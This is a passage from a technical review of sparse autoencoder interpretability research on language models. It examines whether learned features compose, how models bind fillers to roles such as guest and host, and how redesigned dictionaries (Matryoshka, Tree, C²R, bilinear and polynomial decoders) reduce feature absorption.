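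The results for thousands of concepts are harder to interpret because the tests used only 5,000 training vectors. With 5,000 concepts and 10 active at once, each concept appeared in only about ten vectors, whereas Bricken and colleagues had billions of vectors. No method learned good directions in this test, and only about 3 percent of the features that the TopK SAE activated were correct. With 10,000 concepts, even the dictionary learned together with FISTA scored only about 0.3. These failures may be due as much to scarce data as to the methods.

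### Results for Pythia and Gemma

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how accurately they could classify text using each method's features. They used eight datasets, including news topics, product reviews and programming languages. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Model | Dictionary size | SAE | FISTA with its own learned dictionary | Probe on the original activations |
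|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 92.21% | 92.38% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 94.63% | 95.79% | 95.62% |

In Gemma, FISTA did better than the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and better than the probe on six. The methods rank in the same order as in the artificial experiments with few concepts, but the differences are small. The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, far too few for SAE features to stabilize, judging by the data-size comparison of Ghosh and colleagues.

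More importantly, these tests contain no new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts. Their experiment shows that fresh inference is practical with 16,384 features, but it remains unknown whether SAEs for language models fail on new combinations.

### Components for countries and relations

Groups of features in a real model provide more encouraging evidence. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that work together across layers. For a given prompt, they selected the most active features at each token and linked features in neighbouring layers if their activity had a correlation above 0.9. After removing features active on more than 1 percent of ordinary text, they treated each connected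 group as a component.

A question about China's capital produced one component for China and another for capital cities. Switching off the China component reduced the probability of "Beijing" from 97 percent to almost nothing, and the most likely answers became other capitals (Madrid, Warsaw and Rome). Switching off the capital component instead made words such as "China" more likely, though no answer was clearly ahead.

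Deng and colleagues then switched off one component and amplified another in its place. They counted a change as successful if the model gave the right answer for the new concept or relation, even though the question was still about the old one.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries (capital, currency, language) | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words into three languages | 75% | 98% | 64% |
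| Five transformations of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For example, after a question about China's capital, Deng and colleagues replaced "China" with "Nigeria" and "capital" with "language", and the model gave "English" a probability of 75 percent. If the two replacements succeeded or failed independently, we would expect both to work in 0.96 × 0.93 = 89 percent of cases for countries, which is close to the actual 90 percent. For translation, the actual rate was lower than the 74 percent we would expect, so the two changes seem to interfere. The comparison is rough because Deng and colleagues chose the steering strengths separately for single and joint changes.

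Whole components worked better than single features. When the researchers used only the most influential feature for each concept and relation, joint changes on the country task succeeded 75 percent of the time. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, joint changes with whole components succeeded 92 percent of the time.

The country results show that the same parts can work in different pairings, but not that they work in pairings new to the model. Gemma had already learned every fact in the test. Deng and colleagues also defined the China component as what the China components from all three relations had in common, so none of the pairings was new to the method. They selected components by hand and chose the strengths that gave the highest success rates on the test questions. A country and a relation are also different kinds of thing, so the model did not have to represent which of two similar fillers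 belonged in which slot.

The verb task shows that recombination depends heavily on finding the right components. Changing the relation to "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked, even though Deng and colleagues used separate components for each pairing of verb and transformation. One component meant to represent "sink" led the model to answer "sought" and "slid" instead of "sank", so it may have represented words that start with S. Switching off verb components reduced accuracy on all three tasks to between 63 and 73 percent, whereas removing country components barely affected the other questions.

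### When do effects add up?

A part should ideally have the same effect whichever other parts are active. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how far this holds in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* by removing different subsets of the 16 most active features at one position in a text. They fitted an additive model to 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others. The additive model gives each feature one fixed effect on the language model's behaviour. Their main measure is the share of the variation in behaviour that the additive model leaves unexplained.

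An additive model can leave little variation unexplained even when two features interact strongly. Suppose the model's preference for an answer is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either alone and 3 with both. The separate effects add up to only 2, so the features strongly reinforce each other. But the best additive model gives each feature an effect of 1.5 and predicts −0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75 for the four cases, which leaves only about 5 percent of the variation unexplained.

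Ma and colleagues studied six behaviours in each of three models, including copying, grammatical agreement and factual recall. In many cases the additive model explained most of the variation. To check whether the choice of features mattered, they replaced the features with other directions that spanned the same space and had the same sum. The additive model left less variation unexplained with the SAE features than with the other directions in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, it left 2.2 percent unexplained with the features and 12.0 percent with the other directions. This is good evidence that SAE features are better units than arbitrary directions for describing joint effects.

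Adding a term for each pair of features improved predictions in all 18 settings, but only slightly, because the additive model was already accurate. The average correlation between the predicted and true rankings of subsets by effect rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Steering with combined feature directions was much less predictable. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the correlation was 0.587 for the additive model and 0.779 with pair terms. The size of the change seems to matter, because effects were more additive in eight of nine settings when the researchers halved the features' contributions instead of removing them.

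Overlapping directions are one source of interference. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 10 units of one also adds 5 units along the other. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses this overlap to explain why features with many close neighbours need a smaller push to change a model's behaviour, provided the neighbours promote the same behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering when similar features are used together. That makes sense if the similar features are fragments of one concept that the dictionary has split, but a single fragment would then be a poor primitive.

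Features can interfere even when their directions barely overlap. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines features for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, with pairwise similarities of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11. Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three at the same setting replaced much of the content with placeholder text, which adding up the separate effects would not have predicted.

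The size of the change does not explain the damage. A strict detector found placeholder patterns in 7 of 72 texts after joint suppression, but in only 6 of 2,400 after changes of the same size in random directions. However, the joint change was larger than the model's typical activation vector while writing. The experiment therefore shows that features can depend on one another under extreme changes, but it is weaker evidence about how they combine in ordinary sentences.

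### Did the model fail or the dictionary?

When a feature set fails on a new combination, the model may still have composed its parts correctly. In the artificial experiments, every vector was an exact sum of its concepts, so the failures could only have come from the dictionary or the encoder. Similarly, Gemma correctly answered all the original questions in Deng and colleagues' verb task, including those about antonyms. It could therefore combine each verb with each transformation, but the components failed to capture how it did so.

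A model can also represent concepts in an orderly way but fail at tasks that combine them. GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, but when asked which day falls a given number of days after another, it does hardly better than guessing. A better sparse autoencoder would not improve its answers.

To tell whether the SAE or the language model fails on a new combination, researchers would have to control what each was trained on. For example, they could leave Thursday visits out of the SAE's training data but use a model whose own training data included many. If the model answers questions about these visits correctly but the features misrepresent them, the SAE is at fault. To test the model, researchers would have to leave Thursday visits out of its training data as well, then check its answers without using the SAE's features.

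Non-additive behaviour alone does not show that either has failed. Suppose Tom receives guests only on weekdays and Ana only at weekends. A model that follows these rules accepts Tuesday visits to Tom and Saturday visits to Ana, and rejects the other two combinations. If we score acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, the best additive model predicts 0.5 for all four and explains none of the variation. The activation vector for each visit could still be the exact sum of a host vector and a day vector, with a later layer applying the rule. A schema with constraints between its slots needs such interactions, so we should expect the model to represent the fillers additively but not always to use them additively.

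## Can a sum of features say who visits whom?

A plain sum of features cannot show who visits whom. If the features for Mara, Tom and visiting have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), "Mara visits Tom" and "Tom visits Mara" both give (1, 1, 1). The sum lacks binding, the marking of which filler belongs to which slot. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys several ways a neural network could supply it.

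A more powerful decoder would not help, because if the same three features have the same strengths in both sentences, any function of those strengths gives the same result for both. This includes the products of feature pairs that *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) adds to an SAE's reconstruction. Either the features must differ between the two visits, or the difference must lie outside the list of strengths.

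### Pairs, products and matrices

The simplest solution is one feature for each pair of role and filler, such as "Mara as guest" and "Tom as host". With n fillers and r roles, this takes nr features. A thousand people in two roles, plus seven days, would need 2,007 features, compared with 1,007 without roles. But people can also be buyers, patients and authors. A hundred such roles would need 100,000 features, and nothing would connect Mara the guest with Mara the host.

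In 1990, Smolensky, who helped build the network of room descriptors, proposed a more systematic scheme called the tensor product. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Binding a filler to a role multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives a table f rᵀ. Adding the tables for all the roles gives one table for the event.

Let Mara be (1, 0), Tom (0, 1), guest (1, 0) and host (0.6, 0.8). The two visits now have different tables:

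| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Mara visits Tom | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Tom visits Mara | 0.6, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

To find the guest, we need a vector whose dot product with "guest" is 1 and with "host" is 0. In this example, that vector is (1, −0.75). Multiplying the first table by it gives (1, 0), which is Mara, and multiplying the second gives (0, 1), which is Tom. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The drawback is that the tables are large. A filler and a role of 512 numbers each produce a table of 262,144 numbers.

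A third scheme applies a different matrix to the filler of each slot. If x is the guest and y the host, then

visit = Ax + By

Suppose Mara is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Tom is (0, 1, 0, 0). A leaves a person's vector unchanged, and B moves its first two entries to the last two positions. Mara's visit to Tom is then A × Mara + B × Tom = (1, 0, 0, 1), and Tom's visit to Mara is A × Tom + B × Mara = (0, 1, 1, 0). The slots can also share dimensions. In a large space, two random rotations A and B send the same person to directions that are nearly at right angles, so we can check whether Mara is the guest by comparing the visit's vector with A × Mara.

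The last two schemes are closely related. A model has to fit the table into its activation space, and if it does so with a fixed linear map, each role acquires its own matrix. If the map multiplies the table's columns by matrices W₁, W₂ and so on, the contribution of a filler f in role r is

(r₁W₁ + r₂W₂ + …) f

A matrix can be a better part than a second set of features by the description-length standard of Gauderis and colleagues. A second copy of a thousand people's directions in 512 dimensions takes 512,000 numbers, but a matrix that produces the copies takes 262,144. The matrix needs fewer numbers whenever there are more fillers (here, people) than dimensions.

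Matrices can also represent one schema inside another. For "Mara promised to visit Tom", a matrix C for "what someone promised" could multiply the vector for the whole visit, so that Mara the guest contributes CA × Mara. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this construction for trees. Because the order of matrix multiplication usually matters, the same filler gets a different vector at each place in the tree.

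None of these schemes is enough if one vector has to represent two visits. "Mara visits Tom and Ana visits Ben" and "Mara visits Ben and Ana visits Tom" both have Mara and Ana as guests and Tom and Ben as hosts, so their feature sums are identical.

A transformer has a separate vector for each token, so it doesn't have to put everything in one vector. Attention, the part of the model that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, can connect the fillers. Wattenberg and Viégas describe two ways to mark the connection. The vector at "Tom" could contain a pointer to the position of "Mara", or the vectors at both names could contain a matching identifier, as records in a database do.

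### What an SAE would find in each case

If a model uses role-specific matrices, Wattenberg and Viégas expect an SAE to learn near-duplicate features, which they call echo features. Suppose there are m concepts, and each activation vector is x + Ay, where x and y are sparse sums of those concepts and A is a role-specific matrix. Each activation is then also a sparse sum of 2m directions, the original m and their transformed versions. A good SAE should therefore find all 2m directions, but nothing would indicate that they come in pairs.

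Echo features would make it harder to change a model's behaviour. A probe trained on sentences in which Mara is the host would find the direction B × Mara, and subtracting that direction would not remove Mara when she is the guest. Later layers might also use the host and guest versions differently, so the best direction for detecting Mara need not be the best one for removing her.

The tensor product can produce even more directions if it binds fillers to each other instead of to roles. Binding Mara to Tom gives a different table from binding Tom to Mara, but a thousand people then produce a million ordered pairs, each with its own direction. Many of these pairs would be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas suspect that something similar explains why Bricken and colleagues found no general feature for English prepositions, but did find one for those in scientific texts and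 another for those in discussions of poetry. Ordinary feature splitting would explain this equally well.

An SAE might learn no features for identifiers. Two identifiers only have to differ from each other to distinguish two visits. If a model assigned them almost at random for each text, an SAE would have no recurring direction to learn.

These predictions concern idealised models, and Wattenberg and Viégas call them conjectural. They suggest looking for a single linear map that turns many features into their duplicates. Such a map would be strong evidence for role-specific matrices. It would also make the duplicates acceptable as parts of a schema, because "Mara as guest" and "Mara as host" would be the same filler in two slots rather than unrelated features.

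### Identifiers in language models

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of identifiers. They gave language models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They hypothesized that the vector at each name is the sum of a vector for the person and an identifier for the pair, and that the vector at each country is the sum of a vector for the country and the same identifier as its paired name. To answer a question about Bob, the model would select the country whose identifier matches his.

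They estimated the difference between the first and second identifiers by averaging over many texts. They then used it to swap the identifiers in LLaMA 30B without changing the names or countries. The table gives the accuracy of the answers, scored against the original text.

| Identifiers exchanged | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
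| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of identifiers made the model pair each person with the wrong country, and swapping both sets restored the right pairs. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect. This is strong causal evidence that addition can take part in binding, provided that the sum includes an identifier and each filler has its own vector.

Moving the vectors to each other's positions barely changed the answers, so the identifiers were not simply word positions. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested. Identifiers from one task also worked in others, though one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

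But these identifiers mark which items belong together. The experiment did not need them to mark roles, because a person and a country are easy to tell apart. In a visit, people fill both roles, so a shared identifier for Mara and Tom would distinguish their visit from Ana's visit to Ben but would not show who is the guest.

Later work found that item order matters more than this account suggests. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a subspace that encodes the order in which items appear and showed that changing it affects binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested how models keep track of longer lists.

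In their example, one text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and ends with a question about what Tim loves. A second text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and ends with a question about what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second text into the first. The answer becomes "jam" if that vector means "the second pair", "ale" if it means "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the word "pie".

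The language models used all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, position determined Gemma 2 2B's answers near the beginning and end of the list, but explained only about 20 percent of its behaviour in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a model that combines the three mechanisms, and its next-word predictions showed 95 percent agreement with those of the language models. Binding is therefore unlikely to correspond to a single feature or a single kind of identifier. A description of how a model finds Tom's guest might have to change with the number of other visits in the text.

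### Role features in trained SAEs

The most direct test with SAEs is in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026), which used sentences such as "the intern will visit the scientist", with 77 occupations as subject or object and five verbs. It studied three embedding models and three language models, taking the language models' vectors at the final full stop.

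These single vectors record the roles. In the language model Qwen3-8B, a linear probe identified the subject with 99.9 percent accuracy, and another did equally well for the object. If the vector had contained the two occupations without their roles, a probe could have done little better than guess between them, with about 50 percent accuracy.

Zhang and McCoy then trained TopK SAEs on the vectors and compared the features with 159 role-filler pairs (77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs). Their quality score is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence with its best-matching pair than on one without it, with ties counting as half. The average score ranged from 73 to 98 percent across the six models. Training with labels that assigned a pair to each feature raised the scores to between 97 and almost 100 percent.

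However, a high score on this measure is little evidence that an SAE has learned roles. A feature that was active for "actor" in any role would be active in every sentence with the actor as subject, and in only one in 77 of the others, where the actor is the object. It would therefore score about 99.4 percent for "actor as subject". All the unlabelled SAEs scored lower, so they may or may not have learned role-specific features. Some of the labelled SAEs scored higher, which would be hard to do using only features that ignore roles.

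In their other main result, Zhang and McCoy built an SAE of similar quality from tensor products. They trained a small network to predict the model's vector for each sentence from its subject, verb and object, using one vector for each filler and one for each role. From this network they calculated the encoder weights of an SAE with a feature for each role-filler pair. These features scored between 95 and almost 100 percent, although they were all built from the same set of fillers and roles.

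The shared set of features also predicted new combinations. In a separate test on sentence embeddings, Zhang and McCoy left out of training every sentence with any of seven occupations as its subject or any of seven others as its object. Their network explained 95.1 percent of the variance in the embeddings of sentences with these new pairings of occupation and role, compared with 97.3 percent for familiar ones. It could therefore predict what "professor" contributes as a subject after seeing it only as an object, which a list of unrelated pair features could not do.

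This is good evidence that the duplicates have a common structure, but the embedding models' training data may have included professors in both roles many times. Tensor products also fit language models less well, explaining 64 to 74 percent of the variance, compared with at least 90 percent for the embedding models. And every sentence had the same form, so the grammatical subject was always the first noun.

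In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found role-specific features in GPT-2 without labelling them in advance. The prompts had the form "When Mara and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mara". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the vectors at the last word. For each of 16 names, at least one feature had an average strength of 30 or more when that person was the recipient and 7 or less when they were the giver.

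These features are what we would expect if the dictionary stores role-filler pairs, but the recipient's name is also the next word, so a feature for "Mara as recipient" could instead be one for "the next word is Mara". The model also did not depend heavily on the features. Removing one reduced the model's preference for the correct name, usually about 3.7, by 0.67 on average. With 15 of them removed, the model still preferred the correct name on 98 percent of prompts.

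The features also did not extend cleanly to new people. For eight names that were not in the SAE's training data, the most active feature was never one of the ten most selective. One feature was most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. GPT-2 still completed all the prompts with new names correctly, so it could bind names for which this dictionary had no separate role features. The study is small and its SAE was trained on only 2,000 prompts, so a larger dictionary might do better.

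### Fillers in the dictionary, structure in the wiring

One defense of features is that they only have to supply the fillers, while the model binds those fillers through the connections between features or between token positions. An SAE processes each token separately, so "Mara visits Tom" activates the "Mara" feature at the first word and the "Tom" feature at the last, and "Tom visits Mara" does the reverse. The two sentences have the same sum of features only if we discard the positions.

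Munigety's results give this defence some support, because one part of the wiring was more stable than the features. Copying the output of a single attention head from a prompt with different names was enough to shift GPT-2's preference to those names. When Munigety reworded the prompts, copying this head's output had almost the same effect. The role-specific features were still active, but removing them had less than half its previous effect.

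Rumelhart and colleagues had also placed the schema in the connections between units. In Phillips's example of coloured shapes, a separate column of locations bound the colours to the shapes. Neither approach required a unit to contain its own role.

Positions alone do not determine who is the guest, though, since "Tom gets a visit from Mara" reverses the order of the names but keeps the roles the same. The model has to work out the roles later from word order and grammar. It may also combine the results in one vector, as it did at the full stop in Zhang and McCoy's sentences. A dictionary for that vector needs features that differ by role, or it will lose the distinction that the probes could detect.

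The defence also implies that the schema's structure is not in the dictionary. Features for people and days could fill VISIT's slots, but the guest and host slots themselves would be matrices, identifiers or patterns of attention. Two models could have the same features for people and days even if only one of them could tell guests from hosts. To describe VISIT, we would need to list these binding operations as well as the features. An SAE trained without labels does not provide this list, and Zhang and McCoy supplied the roles of subject, verb and object themselves.

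## Do dictionaries designed for composition do better?

Many of the failures described so far come from the standard training objective, so researchers have tried to change it. Some new dictionaries arrange features in a hierarchy. Others let a feature cover several dimensions, let features interact when they rebuild the vector, or learn concepts named in advance by a person. The hierarchical designs clearly reduce absorption, but none of these dictionaries records which filler belongs to which slot unless someone labels the slots.

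### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation vector on their own. If ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, the training loss adds up the errors at several cut-off points:

L = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, used cut-offs at 1/32, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of the dictionary, as well as the whole dictionary.

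This penalizes absorption. Suppose the vector for a Tuesday is p + t, where p and t are perpendicular unit vectors for "weekday" and "Tuesday", and the smallest group contains the "weekday" latent but not the "Tuesday" latent. The group's squared error is 1 if "weekday" is active, because only t is missing, but 2 if "Tuesday" has absorbed "weekday", because the group then reconstructs nothing. In a plain SAE with λ = 0.1, the same absorption would reduce the loss by about 0.06.

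But the smallest group is itself a narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries tend to merge concepts that occur together. If it has room for one weekday feature and the five weekdays are equally common, a feature pointing exactly along p leaves an average error of 1. A feature that also points slightly towards each of the five days lowers the error to 0.8. The general feature then stays active when it should, but its direction is partly made up of the directions for specific days.

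Nesting doesn't guarantee that the next training run will learn the same features. Martin-Linares and Ling tried to build a reusable core for Gemma 2 2B by repeating a cycle of training and selection. After each run, they scored the most general features by their effect on the model's next-word predictions and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90 percent of the total effect. They then fixed those features' encoder weights and reset everything else for the next run. After seven runs with about 65,000 features each, 197 features had been selected in both of the last two. This shows that the 197 stay useful when the rest of the dictionary changes. It is weaker evidence that training would produce the same features again, because their encoder weights were carried over from run to run.

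### Features arranged in a tree

Unlike a Matryoshka SAE, the Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues specifies which general feature a specific one belongs to, by giving each feature at most one parent.

1. The encoder computes the feature strengths as usual.
2. Any feature whose parent is inactive has its strength set to zero.
3. The decoder reconstructs the vector from the top level of the tree, then from the top two levels, and so on. The loss adds up the errors.
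4. From time to time, the training procedure takes features that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens and moves them to parents with a large accumulated error.

If "weekday" is the parent of "Tuesday", then "Tuesday" can never be active without it, which rules out complete absorption for that pair. Partial absorption is still possible, because the parent only has to be slightly active. The rule can also spread mistakes, since the "Tuesday" feature can't activate on a Tuesday if the "weekday" feature fails to. Allowing only one parent is restrictive, because "Tuesday" is both a weekday and a capitalised word. Bricken and colleagues had found that real features both split and merge as dictionaries grow, which doesn't fit a tree.

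Cao and colleagues compared SAEs on GPT-2 Small, each with 24,000 features, of which 32 to 80 were active at a time. The Tree SAE was about as good as the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, and both were better than a TopK SAE. Although the Tree SAE's features were slightly more similar to one another than the Matryoshka SAE's, it reconstructed the activations better than either of the other two.

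The Tree SAE also found more genuine pairs of general and specific features. To test whether pairs were genuine, Cao and colleagues trained a probe for each specific concept and checked whether the directions of both features were among the five closest to the probe's. The Tree SAE's objective favours pairs that pass this test, so the result is better evidence that training worked as intended than that the Tree SAE has an advantage on an independent task. Its main drawback was that many features were never active.

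### Choosing features one at a time

In 2025, Costa and colleagues proposed matching-pursuit SAEs, which change the encoder. The new encoder picks the feature that best matches the vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats these steps on the remainder.

In the early two-dimensional example, the one-pass encoder missed "guest" when "Tuesday" was also present, and the squared error was 0.64. Matching pursuit first gives "Tuesday" a strength of 1.4, then finds "guest" at 0.64 in the remainder, then adds 0.38 to "Tuesday". These steps reduce the squared error to 0.08, and further steps approach the true strengths of 2 for "Tuesday" and 1 for "guest".

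The method can still favour absorption. If the dictionary contains both "weekday" and a feature halfway between "weekday" and "Tuesday", the halfway feature is the best match for Tuesday. Subtracting it leaves nothing that matches "weekday", so "weekday" isn't selected. This may be why matching pursuit had the best reconstruction in Cao and colleagues' comparison but did worse than TopK on absorption and splitting. Choosing features one after another also takes more computation than a single pass.

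### Consistency across a batch

Ordinary sparsity penalties judge each input separately. C²R, short for cross-sample consistency regularization, adds a penalty that looks at a whole batch of inputs. Jin and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. For each feature i, find the feature j with the most similar direction.
2. Treat the strengths of feature i across the batch as one long vector Zᵢ, and do the same for feature j.
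3. Add the lengths of these two vectors, and multiply the sum by the squared cosine similarity ρ² of the two features' directions. Negative similarities count as zero.
4. Average the results over all n features.

In symbols, the penalty is

(1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢⱼ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Suppose a batch contains five weekdays, one of them a Tuesday. Without absorption, the "weekday" feature has strength 1 five times and the "Tuesday" feature has strength 1 once. The total activity is 6, and the two lengths add up to √5 + 1, or 3.24. With complete absorption, "weekday" has strength 1 only four times and "Tuesday" has strength √2 once. The total activity falls to 5.41, but the sum of the lengths rises to 2 + √2, or 3.41. Absorption therefore lowers an ordinary penalty here but raises one based on the sum of lengths.

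The sum alone would still favor a little absorption. In this example it is lowest, at 3.16, when "Tuesday" absorbs one third of the strength of "weekday". Multiplying by the similarity removes that incentive, because the penalty is zero when the two directions are at right angles. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping directions apart, which an earlier method called OrtSAE does without using activity across the batch.

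Jin and colleagues compared these methods on Gemma 2 2B. The plain SAE was a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number on each input. All four dictionaries had 65,536 features and a limit of 100 active features. The figures are averages over five training runs. The similarity column gives the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary. The last column measures how well the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions when they replace its activations, where 1 is perfect.

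| SAE | Similarity | Absorption | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 19.1% | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 3.6% | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 8.2% | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 6.6% | 0.9628 |

All three redesigns reduced absorption considerably. Jin and colleagues write that C²R had the lowest absorption in this test, but their figures show a lower rate for the Matryoshka SAE. The uncertainty ranges for C²R and OrtSAE also overlap, so these five runs don't clearly show which of the two has less.

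In a later layer of Gemma, the Matryoshka SAE tied with C²R for the best score, so its small loss in predictions was not universal either. In Qwen3-8B, C²R had the lowest absorption, at 0.2 percent, but the plain SAE was already at 0.7 percent and preserved predictions slightly better. C²R needs no labels. It also adds little computation, because the researchers applied the penalty only every fifth training step and searched for similar features within random blocks of the dictionary.

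### Units for curved shapes

A hierarchy can connect "Tuesday" to "weekday" but doesn't encode that Wednesday comes next. Dalili and Mahdavi's groups of six features, which had reduced absorption, are one way to give a concept several dimensions. Bilinear autoencoders, which replace the usual feature with a quadratic one, are another. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) introduced the approach, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) developed it further.

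Where a ReLU feature cuts off negative values of its weighted sum w · h, the simplest quadratic unit squares the sum. More complex units add or subtract several squares:

zᵢ = hᵀWᵢh = Σⱼ λⱼ (vⱼ · h)²

The vectors vⱼ are perpendicular directions, and the numbers λⱼ are their weights. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1. A unit that adds the squares of the two coordinates has the value 1 for all seven days, so it can represent "day of the week" as a whole. The two directions define the plane of the circle, and the original vector's position in that plane identifies the day.

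The training objective is also different. The autoencoder reconstructs the table of products hhᵀ, which contains every number in h multiplied by every other:

hhᵀ ≈ Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ

For a vector of 768 numbers, this table has 589,824 entries, but an algebraic shortcut avoids writing it out. To encourage sparsity, Dooms and colleagues look at each unit's values z on n inputs and penalise

(‖z − b‖₁ / ‖z − b‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

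Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length and b is the unit's learned offset. The penalty is 0 if the unit's value differs from b on only one input, and 1 if it differs equally on all of them. Doubling every difference leaves the penalty unchanged, so training can't lower it by shrinking the values.

Squaring loses the sign. In a circle of months centred on zero, January and July are opposite each other, so a unit that squares positions in that plane gives the same output for both. The original vector still differs between the two months, so the schema would have to use the plane together with the vector, as it did with groups of ordinary features.

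Dooms and colleagues also prove that quadratic units respond to far fewer random vectors than ReLU features, by a factor of about 10⁵⁶ in 1,024 dimensions. The proof uses a threshold of 0.5 for both, but a squared projection exceeds 0.5 only when the projection itself exceeds 0.71 in size, so much of the difference comes from the quadratic unit's stricter threshold. With equivalent thresholds, the quadratic unit would respond to twice as many random vectors as the ReLU feature, because it accepts both signs.

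The evidence from language models is encouraging, but it mostly concerns the shape of representations. The 2025 work found an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year using only the autoencoder's weights. In Qwen 3.5, one unit was active on years, while another responded to words related to the United States and clustered them by meaning. Dooms and colleagues report that units with several directions improved reconstruction. Bilinear autoencoders with different built-in assumptions recovered the same subspace of activations, although their individual units differed. This fits the earlier finding that subspaces reappear more reliably than single features. Since a bilinear autoencoder reconstructs products, its error is not directly comparable with that of a plain SAE.

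### Decoders that multiply features

Two features together may represent something that neither represents alone. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks", which contains "star" and relates to coffee but is neither a star nor a drink. A plain SAE must represent it either with a separate feature or as the sum of "star" and "coffee".

PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but changes the decoder to

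ĥ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Az is the ordinary weighted sum of features. The next term adds a direction for each pair of active features, scaled by the product of their strengths, and the last term does the same for triples. Suppose the direction for "star" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "coffee" is (0, 1, 0), and the direction for the pair is (0, 0, 1). When both features have strength 1, the decoder returns (1, 1, 1), while the weighted sum alone would give (1, 1, 0). The third number can represent the brand.

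A separate direction for every pair of features would be impractical, because with 16,384 features and vectors of 768 numbers, the table for pairs alone would contain about 200 billion numbers. PolySAE instead converts the feature strengths into a short list and multiplies the entries of that list by themselves, which makes many pairs share the same few interaction directions. With 64 entries each for pairs and triples, this adds only about 690,000 parameters, or 3 percent.

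Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four language models with three methods of enforcing sparsity. Its reconstruction error was similar to that of plain SAEs. Classifiers that used its features scored about 8 percent higher on average on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The strength of an interaction between two features was almost uncorrelated with how often they occurred together (0.06). For the covariance of ordinary SAE features, the correlation was 0.82, which is unsurprising because covariance measures joint activity. The low correlation for PolySAE suggests that its interactions capture more than how often features occur together. Adding the interaction directions to a model's activations also pushed its output towards the combined meaning.

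Products can't separate two inputs whose features have the same strengths, as with Mara's and Tom's visits. If "a film star drank coffee" and "Starbucks" were such a pair, the decoder would add the brand direction to both. PolySAE also replaces the assumption that a feature always contributes the same vector with an explicit rule for how the contribution changes. This could be compatible with a schema account if the rule also held in new combinations.

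Claflin trained a 50,000-feature SAE jointly with components that combine its features, using only the final reconstruction error as the loss. On OpenLLaMA-3B, the error fell 41.3 percent, from 0.275 to 0.162. But the added components held about 32 percent of the parameters, so the dictionaries compared were not equal in size. Most of the improvement came from a linear component. On a measure of how far the model's predictions changed, the linear component alone reduced the error by 50.9 percent, the multiplying component alone by 8.6 percent, and both together by 51.9 percent.

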